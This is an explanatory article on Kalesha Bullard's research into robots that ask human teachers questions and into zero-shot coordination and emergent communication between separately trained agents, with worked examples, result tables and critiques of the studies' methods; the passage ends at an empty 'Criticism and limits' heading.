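# Kalesha Bullard's research on coordination among agents and views on cooperative AI

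## Kalesha Bullard's career and the problem of coordination

Kalesha Bullard is a computer scientist who studies how artificial agents learn from, communicate with and coordinate with people and one another. In this field, an agent is any program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Much AI research deals with a single agent in surroundings that do not learn or plan. Bullard studies agents that interact with others, such as a human teacher who answers a robot's questions or another program that was trained separately. Her work also touches on cooperative AI, a younger field that looks for ways AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare.

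Most of Bullard's publications are technical. The entry *Kalesha Bullard* in the bibliographic database CSAuthors lists at least 17 papers between 2011 and 2024. One of Bullard's few statements of opinion is a short 2025 talk, which argued that groups of agents can have abilities that no member has alone, and that such groups pose new problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values and aims people intend.

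### From Georgia Tech to DeepMind

Bullard was teaching mathematics with Teach for America when a summer research programme prompted a change of career to computer science, according to Maderer (2017) in *Women of Robotics*, a feature for Georgia Tech's news site. When the feature was published, Bullard was a doctoral student teaching Curi, a talking robot that learned by asking questions. "Now I'm teaching a robot how to be an active learner," Bullard told Maderer. In machine learning, an active learner chooses what to ask its teacher instead of simply waiting for examples.

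Bullard's dissertation, *Managing learning interactions for collaborative robot learning* (2019), grew out of that work. In it, Bullard studied how a robot should decide which questions to ask a human partner, and when. Georgia Tech dates it 11 September 2019. CSAuthors gives 2020, but the university's date is more reliable and matches the year Bullard's own biography gives for the doctorate. The university's catalogue doesn't name the advisor. Bullard's co-authors on the robot-learning papers of those years included Sonia Chernova, then an assistant professor in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, and the roboticist Andrea Thomaz.

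A postdoctoral fellowship at Facebook AI Research followed, and with it a change of partner. The doctoral work had put a learning robot beside a person; at Facebook, Bullard put learning agents beside other learning agents. Two papers on emergent communication came out of this period, in 2020 and 2021. (Emergent communication is signalling that agents develop through training, in place of a language that their designers supply.)

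Those two papers predate Bullard's move to DeepMind. Bullard was an invited speaker at IROS's *5th Workshop on Semantic Policy and Action Representations for Autonomous Robots (SPAR)*, held online on 27 September 2021. According to the speaker biography, Bullard had "recently completed" the Facebook fellowship and was "soon to begin" as a research scientist with DeepMind's multi-agent team. Bullard also sent out the call for papers for a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS 2021, a large annual machine-learning conference. The deadline for papers was 25 September, and the call still lists Bullard's affiliation as Facebook AI Research.

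The earliest dated evidence of Bullard at DeepMind is an overview of the work of DeepMind's Game Theory and Multi-Agent team, which Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) published in the journal *AI Communications*. Bullard is one of its 27 authors, all of whom are affiliated with DeepMind. Bullard therefore moved between about September 2021 and the overview's publication in 2022, and the phrase "soon to begin" suggests the early part of that span. The list of organisers in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) cannot date the move, although it describes Bullard as a research scientist at DeepMind. Somebody updated the list after the event, since it places Noam Brown at OpenAI, whereas the original call placed Brown at Facebook.

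Bullard (2025) said "I am a research scientist at DeepMind" in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published on 22 April 2025. This is the latest dated statement of Bullard's position, and whether Bullard still held it in 2026 is unconfirmed.

The overview also gives a fair picture of the setting for Bullard's later work. Gemp and colleagues describe a team whose interests included computing approximate solutions to standard game theory problems, simulating social dilemmas, and training three-dimensional humanoid figures in difficult team coordination tasks. The team's distinctive aim was to apply DeepMind's deep reinforcement learning resources to many-agent problems in complex environments. The paper is a collective summary with a taxonomy of open challenges, so it is evidence of the team's programme and not of Bullard's individual opinions.

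### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the designer has arranged to be high when things go well. A driving agent might receive 1 for passing an oncoming car safely and 0 for a collision. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action. For a given view of the road, it might be to keep right 70% of the time and left 30%.

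Training alters the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect. In symbols, if r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may do, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The methods for doing this differ a good deal in detail, but the basic step is simple enough. The agent acts, compares the reward with what it had been getting, and makes the actions that did better than usual more probable next time. "Deep" reinforcement learning uses a large neural network to represent the policy.

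A second learning agent complicates this. The quantity to maximise is now J(π₁, π₂), which depends on both policies, so the first agent may have no best policy until we know what the second will do. Both policies also change as the agents learn.

### Which side of the road

Two cars are driving towards each other on a road with no markings and no traffic law. If both drivers keep to their own right, or both keep to their own left, they pass. If one keeps right and the other left, they crash. Each driver gets a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for a crash. This is a coordination problem because the same outcomes reward both agents, but they must make matching choices to reach them.

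Suppose two drivers are trained together, starting from policies that pick a side at random. If a driver's partner keeps right with probability q, the average reward is q for keeping right and 1 − q for keeping left, so right is the better choice whenever q is above one half. At the start q is about one half and neither side is better. But by luck, the first few dozen meetings will contain more successes on one side than on the other. If that side is the right, both drivers shift a little towards it, which raises the average reward for keeping right and shifts them further, until both keep right every time. If the early luck favours the left instead, both end up keeping left every time and score exactly as well.

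Self-play means training or testing an agent with the partners it learned with. Here, the self-play score is a perfect 1 whichever convention emerged, so a researcher who looked only at that number would conclude that the problem was solved. Cross-play exposes the failure by pairing drivers from separate training runs. Each run settled on right or left effectively at random, so the two drivers match only half the time.

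The problem is worse than that average suggests, because any given pair of drivers from different runs either passes safely at every meeting or crashes at every meeting, since each driver's habit is fixed. Two untrained drivers who each tossed a coin at every meeting would also average one half, so self-play had measured only how well the drivers did with one partner.

The figure of one half depends on the assumption that the runs settle independently and are equally likely to end in left-hand or right-hand driving. If each run ends in right-hand driving with probability p, two separately trained drivers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 this is 0.5, its lowest value. At p = 0.9 it is 0.82. Agents' performance in cross-play therefore depends on how much their training has in common, and two laboratories that started from the same code and the same quirks might see less of the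 problem than two that worked without knowledge of each other. Larger groups do worse. If both conventions are equally likely, four drivers from four separate runs all share one only one time in eight.

If passing on the left earned a reward of 0.9 and passing on the right still earned 1, two drivers who could reason from the rules would each see that right was better and could expect the other to see it too. Drivers who learn by trial and error might not settle on the right. Once one driver always keeps left, the other's reward falls from 0.9 to 0 if they switch to the right alone, so a pair that adopts the left early tends to stay there. The original problem, in which both sides are equally good, is harder still because drivers cannot choose a side by reasoning from the rules. Human drivers avoid this difficulty because the convention was set before they started driving.

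A vocabulary is the same sort of convention, but with far more possible versions. With ten meanings and ten signals, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to assign a different signal to each meaning, and every one of these codes works perfectly between agents that share it. If a sender and a receiver come from separate training runs that each settled on a code at random, the receiver will understand one message in ten on average, which is no better than guessing. Bullard singled out this limitation in the abstract for the 2021 talk, noting that the signalling systems that emerge in the usual set-up do not carry over to agents outside the original training group.

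Researchers call success at the first meeting with an independently trained partner zero-shot coordination. The condition is strict because it rules out both prior agreement and time to get used to each other. It may be too strict for drivers who survive a near miss, since they could adjust before the next one. But they may both swerve to the other side at once, and on a road the first meeting may be the one that counts. *Cooperative AI*, the abstract for a 2021 NeurIPS workshop, gives another reason to take the strict case seriously, calling it "highly relevant to human-AI coordination". A person who meets a machine for the first time has had almost no training in common with it.

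### When interests partly conflict

The two-sided road is a shared-interest problem because both drivers always receive the same reward and only need to make matching choices. In a mixed-motive problem, the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Suppose the two cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each driver would like to cross first, neither wants a collision, and if both wait, neither gets across. The table compares illustrative rewards for the bridge and the road.

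| Situation | What the drivers do | Reward to first driver | Reward to second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Both keep right | 1 | 1 |
| Road | Both keep left | 1 | 1 |
| Road | One keeps right, one left | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | First goes, second waits | 3 | 1 |
| Bridge | First waits, second goes | 1 | 3 |
| Bridge | Both go | −5 | −5 |
| Bridge | Both wait | 0 | 0 |

The bridge still contains a coordination problem, since one driver has to go and the other has to wait, but now they disagree about which. A driver who can convince the other that it will go regardless gets 3, so each has a reason to announce "I am not stopping" whether or not that is true. On the road a false signal would be pointless, because the driver who sent it would crash along with the one who believed it. This difference matters for research on communication because agents who can decode each other's messages can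 take them at face value when they share an interest, but not when their motives are mixed.

Conflicting interests can also prevent agents from cooperating, even when they predict each other perfectly. Suppose two drivers share a road in need of repair, and each can do a piece of work that costs the one who does it 3 and benefits each of them by 2. If both work, each ends up with 4 − 3 = 1. But whatever the other does, a driver is better off by 1 staying at home, because the work costs 3 and returns only 2 to the one who does it. Both therefore stay at home and end up with 0. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. A shared convention or vocabulary will not solve it by itself; the incentives have to change, for example through a binding agreement or an institution that enforces one.

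The 2021 workshop divided its programme along this line. Bullard organised it with Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster and Noam Brown, so its text is joint work. Half of the programme concerned how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate in general-sum settings, where the parties' interests need not be directly opposed or fully aligned. The other half concerned how agents coordinate once they have that incentive. In the longer description hosted by the Cooperative AI Foundation, the organisers argued that coordination remains very difficult even when everyone has agreed to cooperate, because the agents still have to establish conventions, a language and a division of labour.

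Bullard's work up to 2021 is almost entirely about agents with shared interests. Later titles in the CSAuthors list move towards mixed motives. A 2023 paper concerns bargaining over coalitions, in which agents gain by joining forces but must still divide the gains. The doctoral research is a very clear case of shared interest, since the robot and its teacher have the same goal, which is for the robot to learn. But the robot's questions take up time and attention from the teacher alone, and Bullard treated both as limited resources that the robot should consider before asking.

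## Robots that ask their teachers questions, 2016 to 2019

A household robot serving pasta might receive an instruction to move the bowl from the cupboard to the counter. Even if it can lift and place objects, it can't follow the instruction unless it can identify the "bowl" and the "cupboard" in that kitchen. Roboticists call the problem of linking a word to the physical thing it stands for symbol grounding. Bullard's whole dissertation, which Sonia Chernova advised, was about this problem.

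In learning from demonstration, a robot learns from examples that a human teacher provides, so what it learns depends on how well the teacher picks them. Bullard saw two difficulties with this. People who know their own kitchen well may be poor teachers, and even a good teacher cannot keep track of what the robot has learned while the objects around it keep changing. In active learning, the robot does some of the choosing by asking about the points where it is most uncertain. But the teacher has limited time and patience. Bullard hypothesized that a robot would learn better if it could ask for several kinds of information and reason about which question to ask and when.

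### Learning a new kitchen from a few demonstrations

Bullard began with a robot that only watched, in work first published in 2016 with Akgun, Chernova and Thomaz. The robot, Curi, stood at a countertop under a camera that recorded colour and depth. Across from it, a person carried out a recipe one step at a time, moving a pot from the stove, a bowl from the cupboard and a bottle of sauce from the refrigerator. The software compared the scene before and after each step and treated the object that had changed most as the one the step was about. It then recorded that object's colour, size, and start and end positions.

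The software used these records to build a statistical model of each object and place in the recipe. Each model was a mixture of Gaussians, a combination of overlapping bell-shaped probability distributions. A bowl model, for example, gave high probability to objects similar in colour and size to the bowls in the demonstrations. To find the bowl in a new scene, the software picked the most probable object, but accepted it only if it was similar enough to the earlier examples.

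Bullard tested this in three mock kitchens with different crockery and layouts. Most of the models reached their best performance after about five or six demonstrations. Two were sometimes enough if they differed from each other. For the stove and the cupboard, two demonstrations with widely spaced objects gave nearly the same models as six. The remaining errors came largely from the camera. In one kitchen, the software missed a red bowl in three of twelve tests, even after eleven training demonstrations. It ranked the right bowl first each time but rejected it because glare made the bowl look too bright or, in one case, because the software had overestimated the bowl's height.

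Models trained in one kitchen did not transfer well to another. When Bullard tested a second recipe, for serving salad, models whose training data included demonstrations from the kitchen in use clearly outperformed those trained only elsewhere. Bullard concluded that a robot must ground its recipe again in each new kitchen.

The experiment's design made that conclusion hard to avoid. The models recognised places only by their coordinates, and Bullard had deliberately moved the places around, so a robot that had learned to look for the cupboard on the right was bound to fail when the cupboard was on the left. A model of what cupboards have in common might have transferred better. One of the researchers also gave all the demonstrations, and Curi never carried out the recipe, so the figure of five or six applies only to recognising things with an expert teacher.

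### What people can tell a robot about features

The kitchen software used a short list of features, or measurable properties, that the researchers had chosen for it. A general-purpose robot has many more to choose from. In the next study Bullard gave the learner 84 features. These included an object's colour, size and weight, but also the position of every joint in the robot's arms and the loudness of the room. With few examples, irrelevant features can mislead the learner. If the robot's left arm happened to be raised each time it saw a drink, the software might learn that a raised arm means a drink.

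Automatic feature selection deals with this by searching the data for features statistically related to the right answers. It needs enough data to tell a real relation from a coincidence, and a robot with a busy teacher doesn't have that much. Bullard asked whether people could supply the missing knowledge, and recruited 30 participants at Georgia Tech to help a robot sort groceries into produce, snacks, cans and jars, and drinks.

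Ten participants selected the features they thought the robot should use, and another ten crossed out features it should ignore. The last ten chose three example objects from each class, and an algorithm worked out the useful features from their choices. The larger tests included extra examples added at random. Members of this last group then also selected or crossed out features, which gave two combined methods. Bullard had to exclude one participant's data, leaving 29, and tested the resulting classifiers on 1,000 images.

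With only 12 training examples, automatic selection was no better than using all 84 features. Direct selection by people was the most accurate method. Its lead was significant over automatic selection, crossing out and examples alone, but not over the two combined methods. With 100 training examples, there was no significant difference between automatic selection, direct selection and the method based on people's examples. Human advice was therefore most useful when the robot had few training examples.

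People communicated better by naming features than through examples, the opposite of what Bullard had expected, possibly because the grocery features were easy to understand. In an online follow-up, 48 people chose features for playing Pac-Man, steering a robot through a crowd, and telling fire from smoke and reflections in thermal images. Their choices closely matched lists that earlier researchers had validated, except in the firefighting task, where the useful features were quantities such as the skewness and entropy of pixel brightness.

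The study's significance levels probably look stronger than they should. Bullard trained ten classifiers using each participant's selected features and counted each classifier as a separate observation, so ten people became a sample of 100, even though results that depend on the same person's choices are not independent. The combined methods used data from only four and five people. But this is the only one of the four studies in which people outside the research team did the teaching.

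### Choosing between three kinds of question

Until this point the robot had not chosen any questions for itself. Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova (2018), in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, gave a learner three kinds to choose from:

- A label question picks out an object and asks what it is.
- A demonstration question names a concept, such as "snack", and asks the teacher to provide an example.
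- A feature question asks which properties help to tell the concepts apart. The learner could ask it only once, since the answer should not change.

The learner had to ground the concepts of main dish, snack, fruit and drink. For each concept, it trained a classifier that gave the probability that an object was an example of it. At every turn, the learner observed a set of objects and could ask one question.

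One baseline learner asked only for demonstrations. Another asked only for labels, always choosing the object with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the learner gave to each label. Entropy is highest when the learner gives every label the same probability. A third learner picked questions of any kind at random.

Under the rule-based strategies, the robot asked questions in a fixed order, starting with the feature question, and could not choose to stay silent. After the feature question, one strategy had it ask only for demonstrations, another only for labels, and a third for a few demonstrations and then labels.

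The decision-theoretic strategy could. It scored the current state of its knowledge, s, as

U(s) = w₁ × discriminability + w₂ × balance

Discriminability is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that a classifier gives to the objects in view, averaged over the four concepts. Balance is the number of examples of the least-represented concept divided by the number for the best-represented one. For each possible question, the learner simulated each answer the teacher might give, retrained its classifiers on that answer, and scored the result. It then averaged the scores, weighted by the likelihood of each answer, and asked the question with the highest average only if that average was higher than its current score.

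Suppose the learner has four examples each of main dish, snack and drink but only two of fruit. Balance is 2/4 = 0.5. Suppose discriminability is also 0.5 and both weights are 0.5, so U is 0.5. If the learner asks for a demonstration of fruit, balance will rise to 3/4 whatever the teacher shows. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of showing a banana, which would raise discriminability to 0.6, and a 40% chance of showing an apple, which would leave it at 0.5. U would then be 0.675 for the banana and 0.625 for the apple, and the average weighted by probability is 0.655. This is higher than the current 0.5, so asking is worthwhile. If the learner expected no question to raise U, it would wait.

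The researchers tested the strategies on two tasks. For packing a lunchbox, they used photographs of 55 household objects that did not change form. Preparing lunch involved only 12 objects at a time but was harder, because pasta might be in a box, a pot or a bowl, and a banana might be whole or sliced.

On the lunchbox task, the accuracy of the rule-based and decision-theoretic learners levelled off after about 20 questions. The baselines needed about 40 and were still less accurate at that point. On the lunch-preparation task, the same learners beat both baselines throughout, and their accuracy levelled off after about 50 questions.

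Much of this advantage came from the feature question. The random learner did about as well as the baselines until it asked that question, and then its accuracy jumped. On the lunchbox task it had 60 questions to choose from at each turn (55 for labels, four for demonstrations and one about features). If each was equally likely, it had only about an even chance of asking about features within its 40 turns. On the other task, with 17 questions to choose from, the chance of doing so within 30 turns was about 84%, and the random learner did catch up with the planned strategies after roughly 30 questions. Much of the result therefore repeats the grocery study's finding that a person's choice of features helps a learner with little data. The teacher was one of the researchers, who would have known which of the 90 features were simulated.

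Deciding when to ask improved accuracy only when the scene changed slowly. When the objects changed every turn, the decision-theoretic learner and the rule-based ones were about equally accurate. When the objects changed every 20 turns, the decision-theoretic learner was significantly more accurate than all the others after 50 questions. In an example run, it spread its 60 questions over 374 turns, saw about 19 versions of the scene, and usually asked soon after a change. The other learners asked at every turn, so they ran out of questions after 60 turns and saw only about three versions.

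That comparison gave every learner the same number of questions but not the same amount of time. The experiment did not include a very simple rule, such as asking one question every six turns, which would also have exposed a learner to many more scenes. The decision-theoretic learner also requested demonstrations more often, and these take a teacher more effort to provide than labels. Such requests made up 32% to 52% of its questions, depending on the task and the rate of change, while Bullard and colleagues reported 13% to 20% for rule-based strategies.

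### Learning when to ask from an expert

The next step was to make the learner take account of the teacher's time and effort. In *Active Learning within Constrained Environments through Imitation of an Expert Questioner*, Bullard, Schroecker and Chernova (2019) roughly scored the mental effort of answering as 2 for demonstration and feature questions, 1 for label questions and 0 for silence.

The new learner scored its situation on seven decision features. Four concerned learning. Discriminability and balance carried over from the earlier work, and the researchers added a measure of how widely each classifier's probabilities varied across objects and another of how far the most likely label led the runner-up. The remaining three concerned the constraints: the share of the question budget already spent, the share of time remaining, and the share of recent turns that had passed without a question.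 The overall score was a weighted sum,

U(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₇φ₇(s)

where each φ is one of the features and each w its weight.

Such weights are hard to set by hand because nobody can easily say how much extra confidence about a banana is worth 1% of the budget. A person who is good at asking questions makes these trade-offs anyway, so the researchers tried to recover the weights from a person's behaviour. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour.

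Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The maximum-entropy version of the method narrows the choice in two steps. It requires the learner's sessions to match the expert's on average in the total of each feature. Among all the probability distributions over sessions that meet this condition, it takes the one with the highest entropy, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the expert showed. In practice the weights change by repeated small corrections:

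change in wᵢ ∝ (expert's average total of φᵢ) − (learner's average total of φᵢ)

If the learner uses its budget faster than the expert, the difference for budget use is negative. The weight on that feature then falls, and in its next practice sessions the learner asks fewer questions, or questions that use less of the budget. The researchers allowed up to 100 rounds of this and kept the weights that performed best on separate validation data.

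One of the authors acted as the expert and gave three demonstrations, with a budget of 15 and a limit of 30 turns. The expert asked about features within the first five turns, relied mostly on label questions, which used little of the budget, and spread those out to catch each change of scene.

The researchers then tested the learned weights on the lunch-preparation task under four combinations of time and budget. They compared the constraint-aware learner with the label-only baseline, the 2018 decision-theoretic learner, and an improved version of the 2018 learner that used all four learning features but ignored the constraints.

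| Turns | Budget | Result for the constraint-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | More accurate than all three others |
| 40 | 500 | More accurate than all three others |
| 150 | 500 | More accurate than all three others |
| 150 | 25 | More accurate than two, equal to the improved decision-theoretic learner |

With ample time and budget, the constraint-aware learner asked 134 questions in the one run that the researchers examined closely, while the improved decision-theoretic learner asked 22 and the 2018 version asked 9. The constraint-aware learner probably asked so many, despite having learned its weights under scarcity, because the weights applied to shares of the budget instead of absolute amounts. A label question used almost 7% of the budget in training but only 0.2% of a budget of 500, so the same weight discouraged it far less.

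The condition with plenty of time and a small question budget most resembles having a teacher who is around all day but does not want many interruptions. In this condition, the constraint-aware learner had no advantage over the improved learner that ignored the budget. Both asked most of their questions early and slowed down between changes of scene. Bullard and the other authors accepted that this result did not support their hypothesis that awareness of constraints improves learning. The constraint-aware learner did better when both time and budget were tight, and it did so on the lunchbox task as well.

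Its success with a large budget is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the experiment left out the rule-based strategies from 2018. A learner that asked the feature question first and then requested a label at every turn would have asked roughly 150 questions in the same time, without learned weights. The label-only baseline also asked at every turn, but it could not ask about features, and the earlier study had found those questions very valuable.

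Both studies of questioning used sets of images. The learner received photographs and simulated readings, such as the object's weight and the robot's arm positions, and changing the scene meant drawing a new set of photographs. The lunch-preparation test set held only 40 images, so each image counted for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody measured how tiring the questions were. The results support the idea that a learner can weigh information against a stated penalty, but they do not show whether a person in a kitchen would find the robot's questions well timed.

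Computing time was another obstacle for the 2018 method. At each turn, a learner with 12 objects and four concepts had to consider 100 combinations of question and answer, and retrain its classifiers for each one. With 55 objects, there were 444 combinations. Bullard's list of unsolved problems included making the method fast enough for a natural conversation.

### Open questions about the teacher

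In these experiments the robot received its budget and time limit as numbers. Bullard suggested that a future robot might infer them from the teacher's behaviour. Someone who keeps checking a watch probably has little time left, and an irritated tone may mean the robot should ask fewer questions. Bullard also proposed that the robot model how each teacher teaches. This would help most with open-ended requests, since the value of asking for "an example of fruit" depends on whether the teacher tends to choose helpful examples.

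Some robots have since become better at timing their requests for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real robot as it explored. They found that with a learned policy, the robot made fewer requests than with fixed rules (10.7 per session against 17), covered more ground and reduced the supervisors' workload. But in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested six small open vision-language models in simulation and found that none properly adjusted how often it asked questions to reflect their stated cost.

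Bullard's other open question was how a robot should ask. The algorithms chose what to ask and when, but the designer had to decide how the robot would deliver the question. A robot with a body can use gestures and other movements as well as speech, and it has to coordinate them so that a person understands the question. It may also need to explain a question that seems redundant, such as why it is asking about a banana it has already seen. Bullard thought user studies would be needed to learn how people respond to such behaviour. In the later work at Facebook, agents also signalled by movement, but another learning agent had to interpret the signal.

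## Communication between agents trained apart, 2020 to 2021

Researchers often study invented signals through a referential game, in which a sender signals an intent and a receiver must guess it. When sending a signal does not reduce the players' payoff, which is known as cheap talk, agents trained apart rarely share a code, as with the vocabulary of ten signals. With five intents and five signals there are 120 possible codes, and two picked at random agree on one of the five intents on average.

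More training does not help, because nothing in the game makes one code better than another. In the two papers from the Facebook fellowship, Bullard, Franziska Meier, Douwe Kiela, Joelle Pineau and Jakob Foerster changed the game so that one code would be best.

### Cheap signals for common intents

The remedy relies on two facts that agents can learn separately. Some signals take more energy than others, as they would for a robot that has to move its limbs, and some intents come up more often than others. The researchers used a Zipf distribution for the intents, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. With five intents, the frequencies are roughly 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09.

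Suppose the five signals cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the commonest intent gets the cheapest signal, the next commonest gets the next cheapest, and so on, the average cost of a message is

0.44 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.14 × 3 + 0.11 × 4 + 0.09 × 5 = 2.19

The reverse order uses 3.81 units of energy, and the other 118 codes also use more than 2.19. Two pairs that each look for the code that uses the least energy should therefore arrive at the same one without ever meeting. An agent with a heavy arm and one with a light arm could use very different amounts of energy and still agree, because only the ranking of the signals by energy has to be the same for both.

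The incentive is much weaker for rare intents. A pair that swaps the signals for the two most common intents raises its average cost by 0.22, but swapping the signals for the two rarest adds only 0.02. Yet if two agents trained apart disagree about the signals for those two rare intents, they will misunderstand a fifth of all messages.

Here the sender and receiver share a reward, so the cost of a signal serves only to single out one code. In economics and biology, the cost usually serves to deter lying.

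### Simulated robot arms

Bullard, Meier and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robot arms in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020). Each arm had four joints and signalled an intent, such as "yes" or "come here", with a movement five steps long. A second neural network, the observer, received the movement and gave each possible intent a probability.

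Training combined two losses, which are numbers to make as small as possible. The prediction loss was

−log p(true intent | movement)

which is about 0.11 when the observer gives the true intent a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 when it gives only 0.2. The energy loss was based on torque, which the software calculated from the change in each joint's speed between steps, so abrupt movements cost more than smooth ones. The researchers also added random noise to the movements. Without it, an arm and its observer could have used differences too small for anyone else to notice.

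The ten arms learned to communicate almost perfectly with their own observers. None of them could immediately do so with an observer from another pair, even with energy costs and uneven frequencies. The researchers then made the task easier by freezing the arms' policies, training a new outside observer on eight of the arms, and testing it on the other two. In some conditions this observer received the whole movement, and in others only the energy the movement used.

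| Intents | Always guessing the commonest | Observer given energy, no pretraining | Observer given energy, pretraining | Observer given movements, no pretraining | Observer given movements, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 97–99.7% | 99.5–99.9% | 67–75% | 66–67% |
| 5 | 44% | 60–76% | 70% | 37–44% | 44% |
| 10 | 34% | 55–61% | 56% | 30–34% | 35–56% |

The ranges arise because some arms had learned with observers that received movements and others with observers that received energy values. When the outside observer received energy values, it always beat the guess, though by less when there were more intents. When it received movements, it clearly beat the guess in only two of twelve conditions.

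Pretraining taught the arms to use little energy for every intent before they learned to communicate. In their introduction, Bullard and colleagues credit the 61% to pretraining, but their detailed results list it among the runs without pretraining and give 56% as the best score with pretraining. The detailed results are more reliable, and they show that pretraining lowered the best scores for both five and ten intents. On the ten-intent task, however, pretraining helped an observer that received movements, raising its best score from 34% to 56%.

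The weak incentive for rare intents was visible during training. In the five-intent task, the most common intent generally took the least energy to communicate, while the energy ranking of the rarer ones kept changing.

The arms' codes clearly had something in common, since an observer could interpret a new arm's movements fairly well from a single number, their energy. But the researchers had told the observer to use energy, and an observer that had to work this out for itself usually failed. The test was also easier than a true first meeting, because the observer had already studied eight arms that had learned by the same method. The test set was small, with only two arms.

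A simpler experiment in the same paper replaced movements with a choice among ten signals, each requiring a different amount of energy. Across five independently trained pairs, cross-play success was 0.15 with uneven intent frequencies alone and 0.58 when energy use was also taken into account, compared with 0.44 for always guessing the most common intent. When several signals required the same energy, success was only 0.35 even with both features. This was a serious problem because a real robot has countless movements that take about the same energy.

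### Other-play

Swapping two signals of equal cost throughout a code changes neither the code's cost nor how well it works for the pair that uses it. Researchers call such a swap a symmetry. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had already found a way to train agents when the designer knows the symmetries, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They also set out the rules of zero-shot coordination that Bullard's papers adopted, which allow designers to agree on a learning method in advance.

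Hu and colleagues illustrated the method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Choosing the same lever earns 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth, and choosing different levers earns nothing. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two strangers match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. In other-play, the software shuffles the nine equivalent levers separately for each agent before every practice game. This makes a preference for a particular 1-point lever useless, so the agents learn to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one they can both identify.

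In symbols, other-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the expected reward, as before, and E now averages over the randomly chosen symmetry φ.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on hints. The interchangeable card colours supplied the symmetries. Agents trained by standard self-play averaged 24 points out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents trained separately. Other-play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.3. Adding a task in which the agents predicted whether cards were playable raised it to 22.1, although that task without other-play had reached 17.7. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot.

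### Finding the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, which is hard to compute for a complicated problem. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, proposed finding them by comparing agents that had trained separately. If two codes differ only by a symmetry, training is equally likely to produce either, so the differences between runs are clues to the symmetries. The algorithm works as follows:

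1. Start with an empty list of symmetries.
2. Train several sender-receiver pairs by other-play with the current list. In the first round this is the same as self-play.
3. For every two successful pairs, search for a relabelling φ that turns one pair's policies into the other's. The search minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ πᵢ(a) log[πᵢ(a)/πⱼ(φ(a))], which is zero when the relabelled policy matches exactly.
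4. Add the relabelling to the list if the remaining mismatch is small enough.
5. Train new pairs with the longer list, and stop once they do about as well in cross-play as in self-play.

The harder of the two test games had five intents and 17 signals. One signal used the least energy, and the other 16 fell into four groups of four, with the same energy use within each group. Suppose the five energy levels are 1 to 5. A pair trained by self-play can save energy by using the level-1 signal for the most common intent and the four level-2 signals for the other four intents. Its average energy use is then 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 2 = 1.56. But the four level-2 signals can be assigned in 24 ways, all using the same energy. Two agents trained apart that both follow this strategy will agree on the most common intent and, on average, on one of the other four, for a success rate of 0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58.

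Other-play rules this out because shuffling makes the four signals in a group indistinguishable. The pair has to use a different energy level for each intent, which raises average energy use to 2.19. It accepts this so that strangers can understand it, much as the lever agents gave up a tenth of a point. Quasi-Equivalence Discovery can reach the same code without a list, because the 24 low-energy codes differ only in swaps of signals that use equal energy, and comparing the codes shows which swaps are possible.

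| Method | Cross-play, every signal has its own cost | Self-play, redundant signals | Cross-play, redundant signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Self-play | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play with known symmetries | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Discarding poor training runs was enough to solve the problem when every signal had a different cost, but not when some signals were redundant. With redundant signals, the best self-play runs reached 0.57, close to the 0.58 predicted above. The new algorithm matched other-play without being given the symmetries in advance.

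Bullard and colleagues then ran the algorithm without one or both of the features that made coordination possible. Without the energy cost alone, success fell to 0.27. A receiver that ignored the signal and gave each intent a probability equal to its frequency would average about 0.28, so 0.27 amounts to no communication. Signals that use the same energy are interchangeable, and none can carry a meaning to an agent trained separately. Without the uneven frequencies, success fell to 0.20, whether or not signals had an energy cost, because when all intents are equally common there is no reason to give the signal that uses the least energy to any particular one.

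### Criticism and limits

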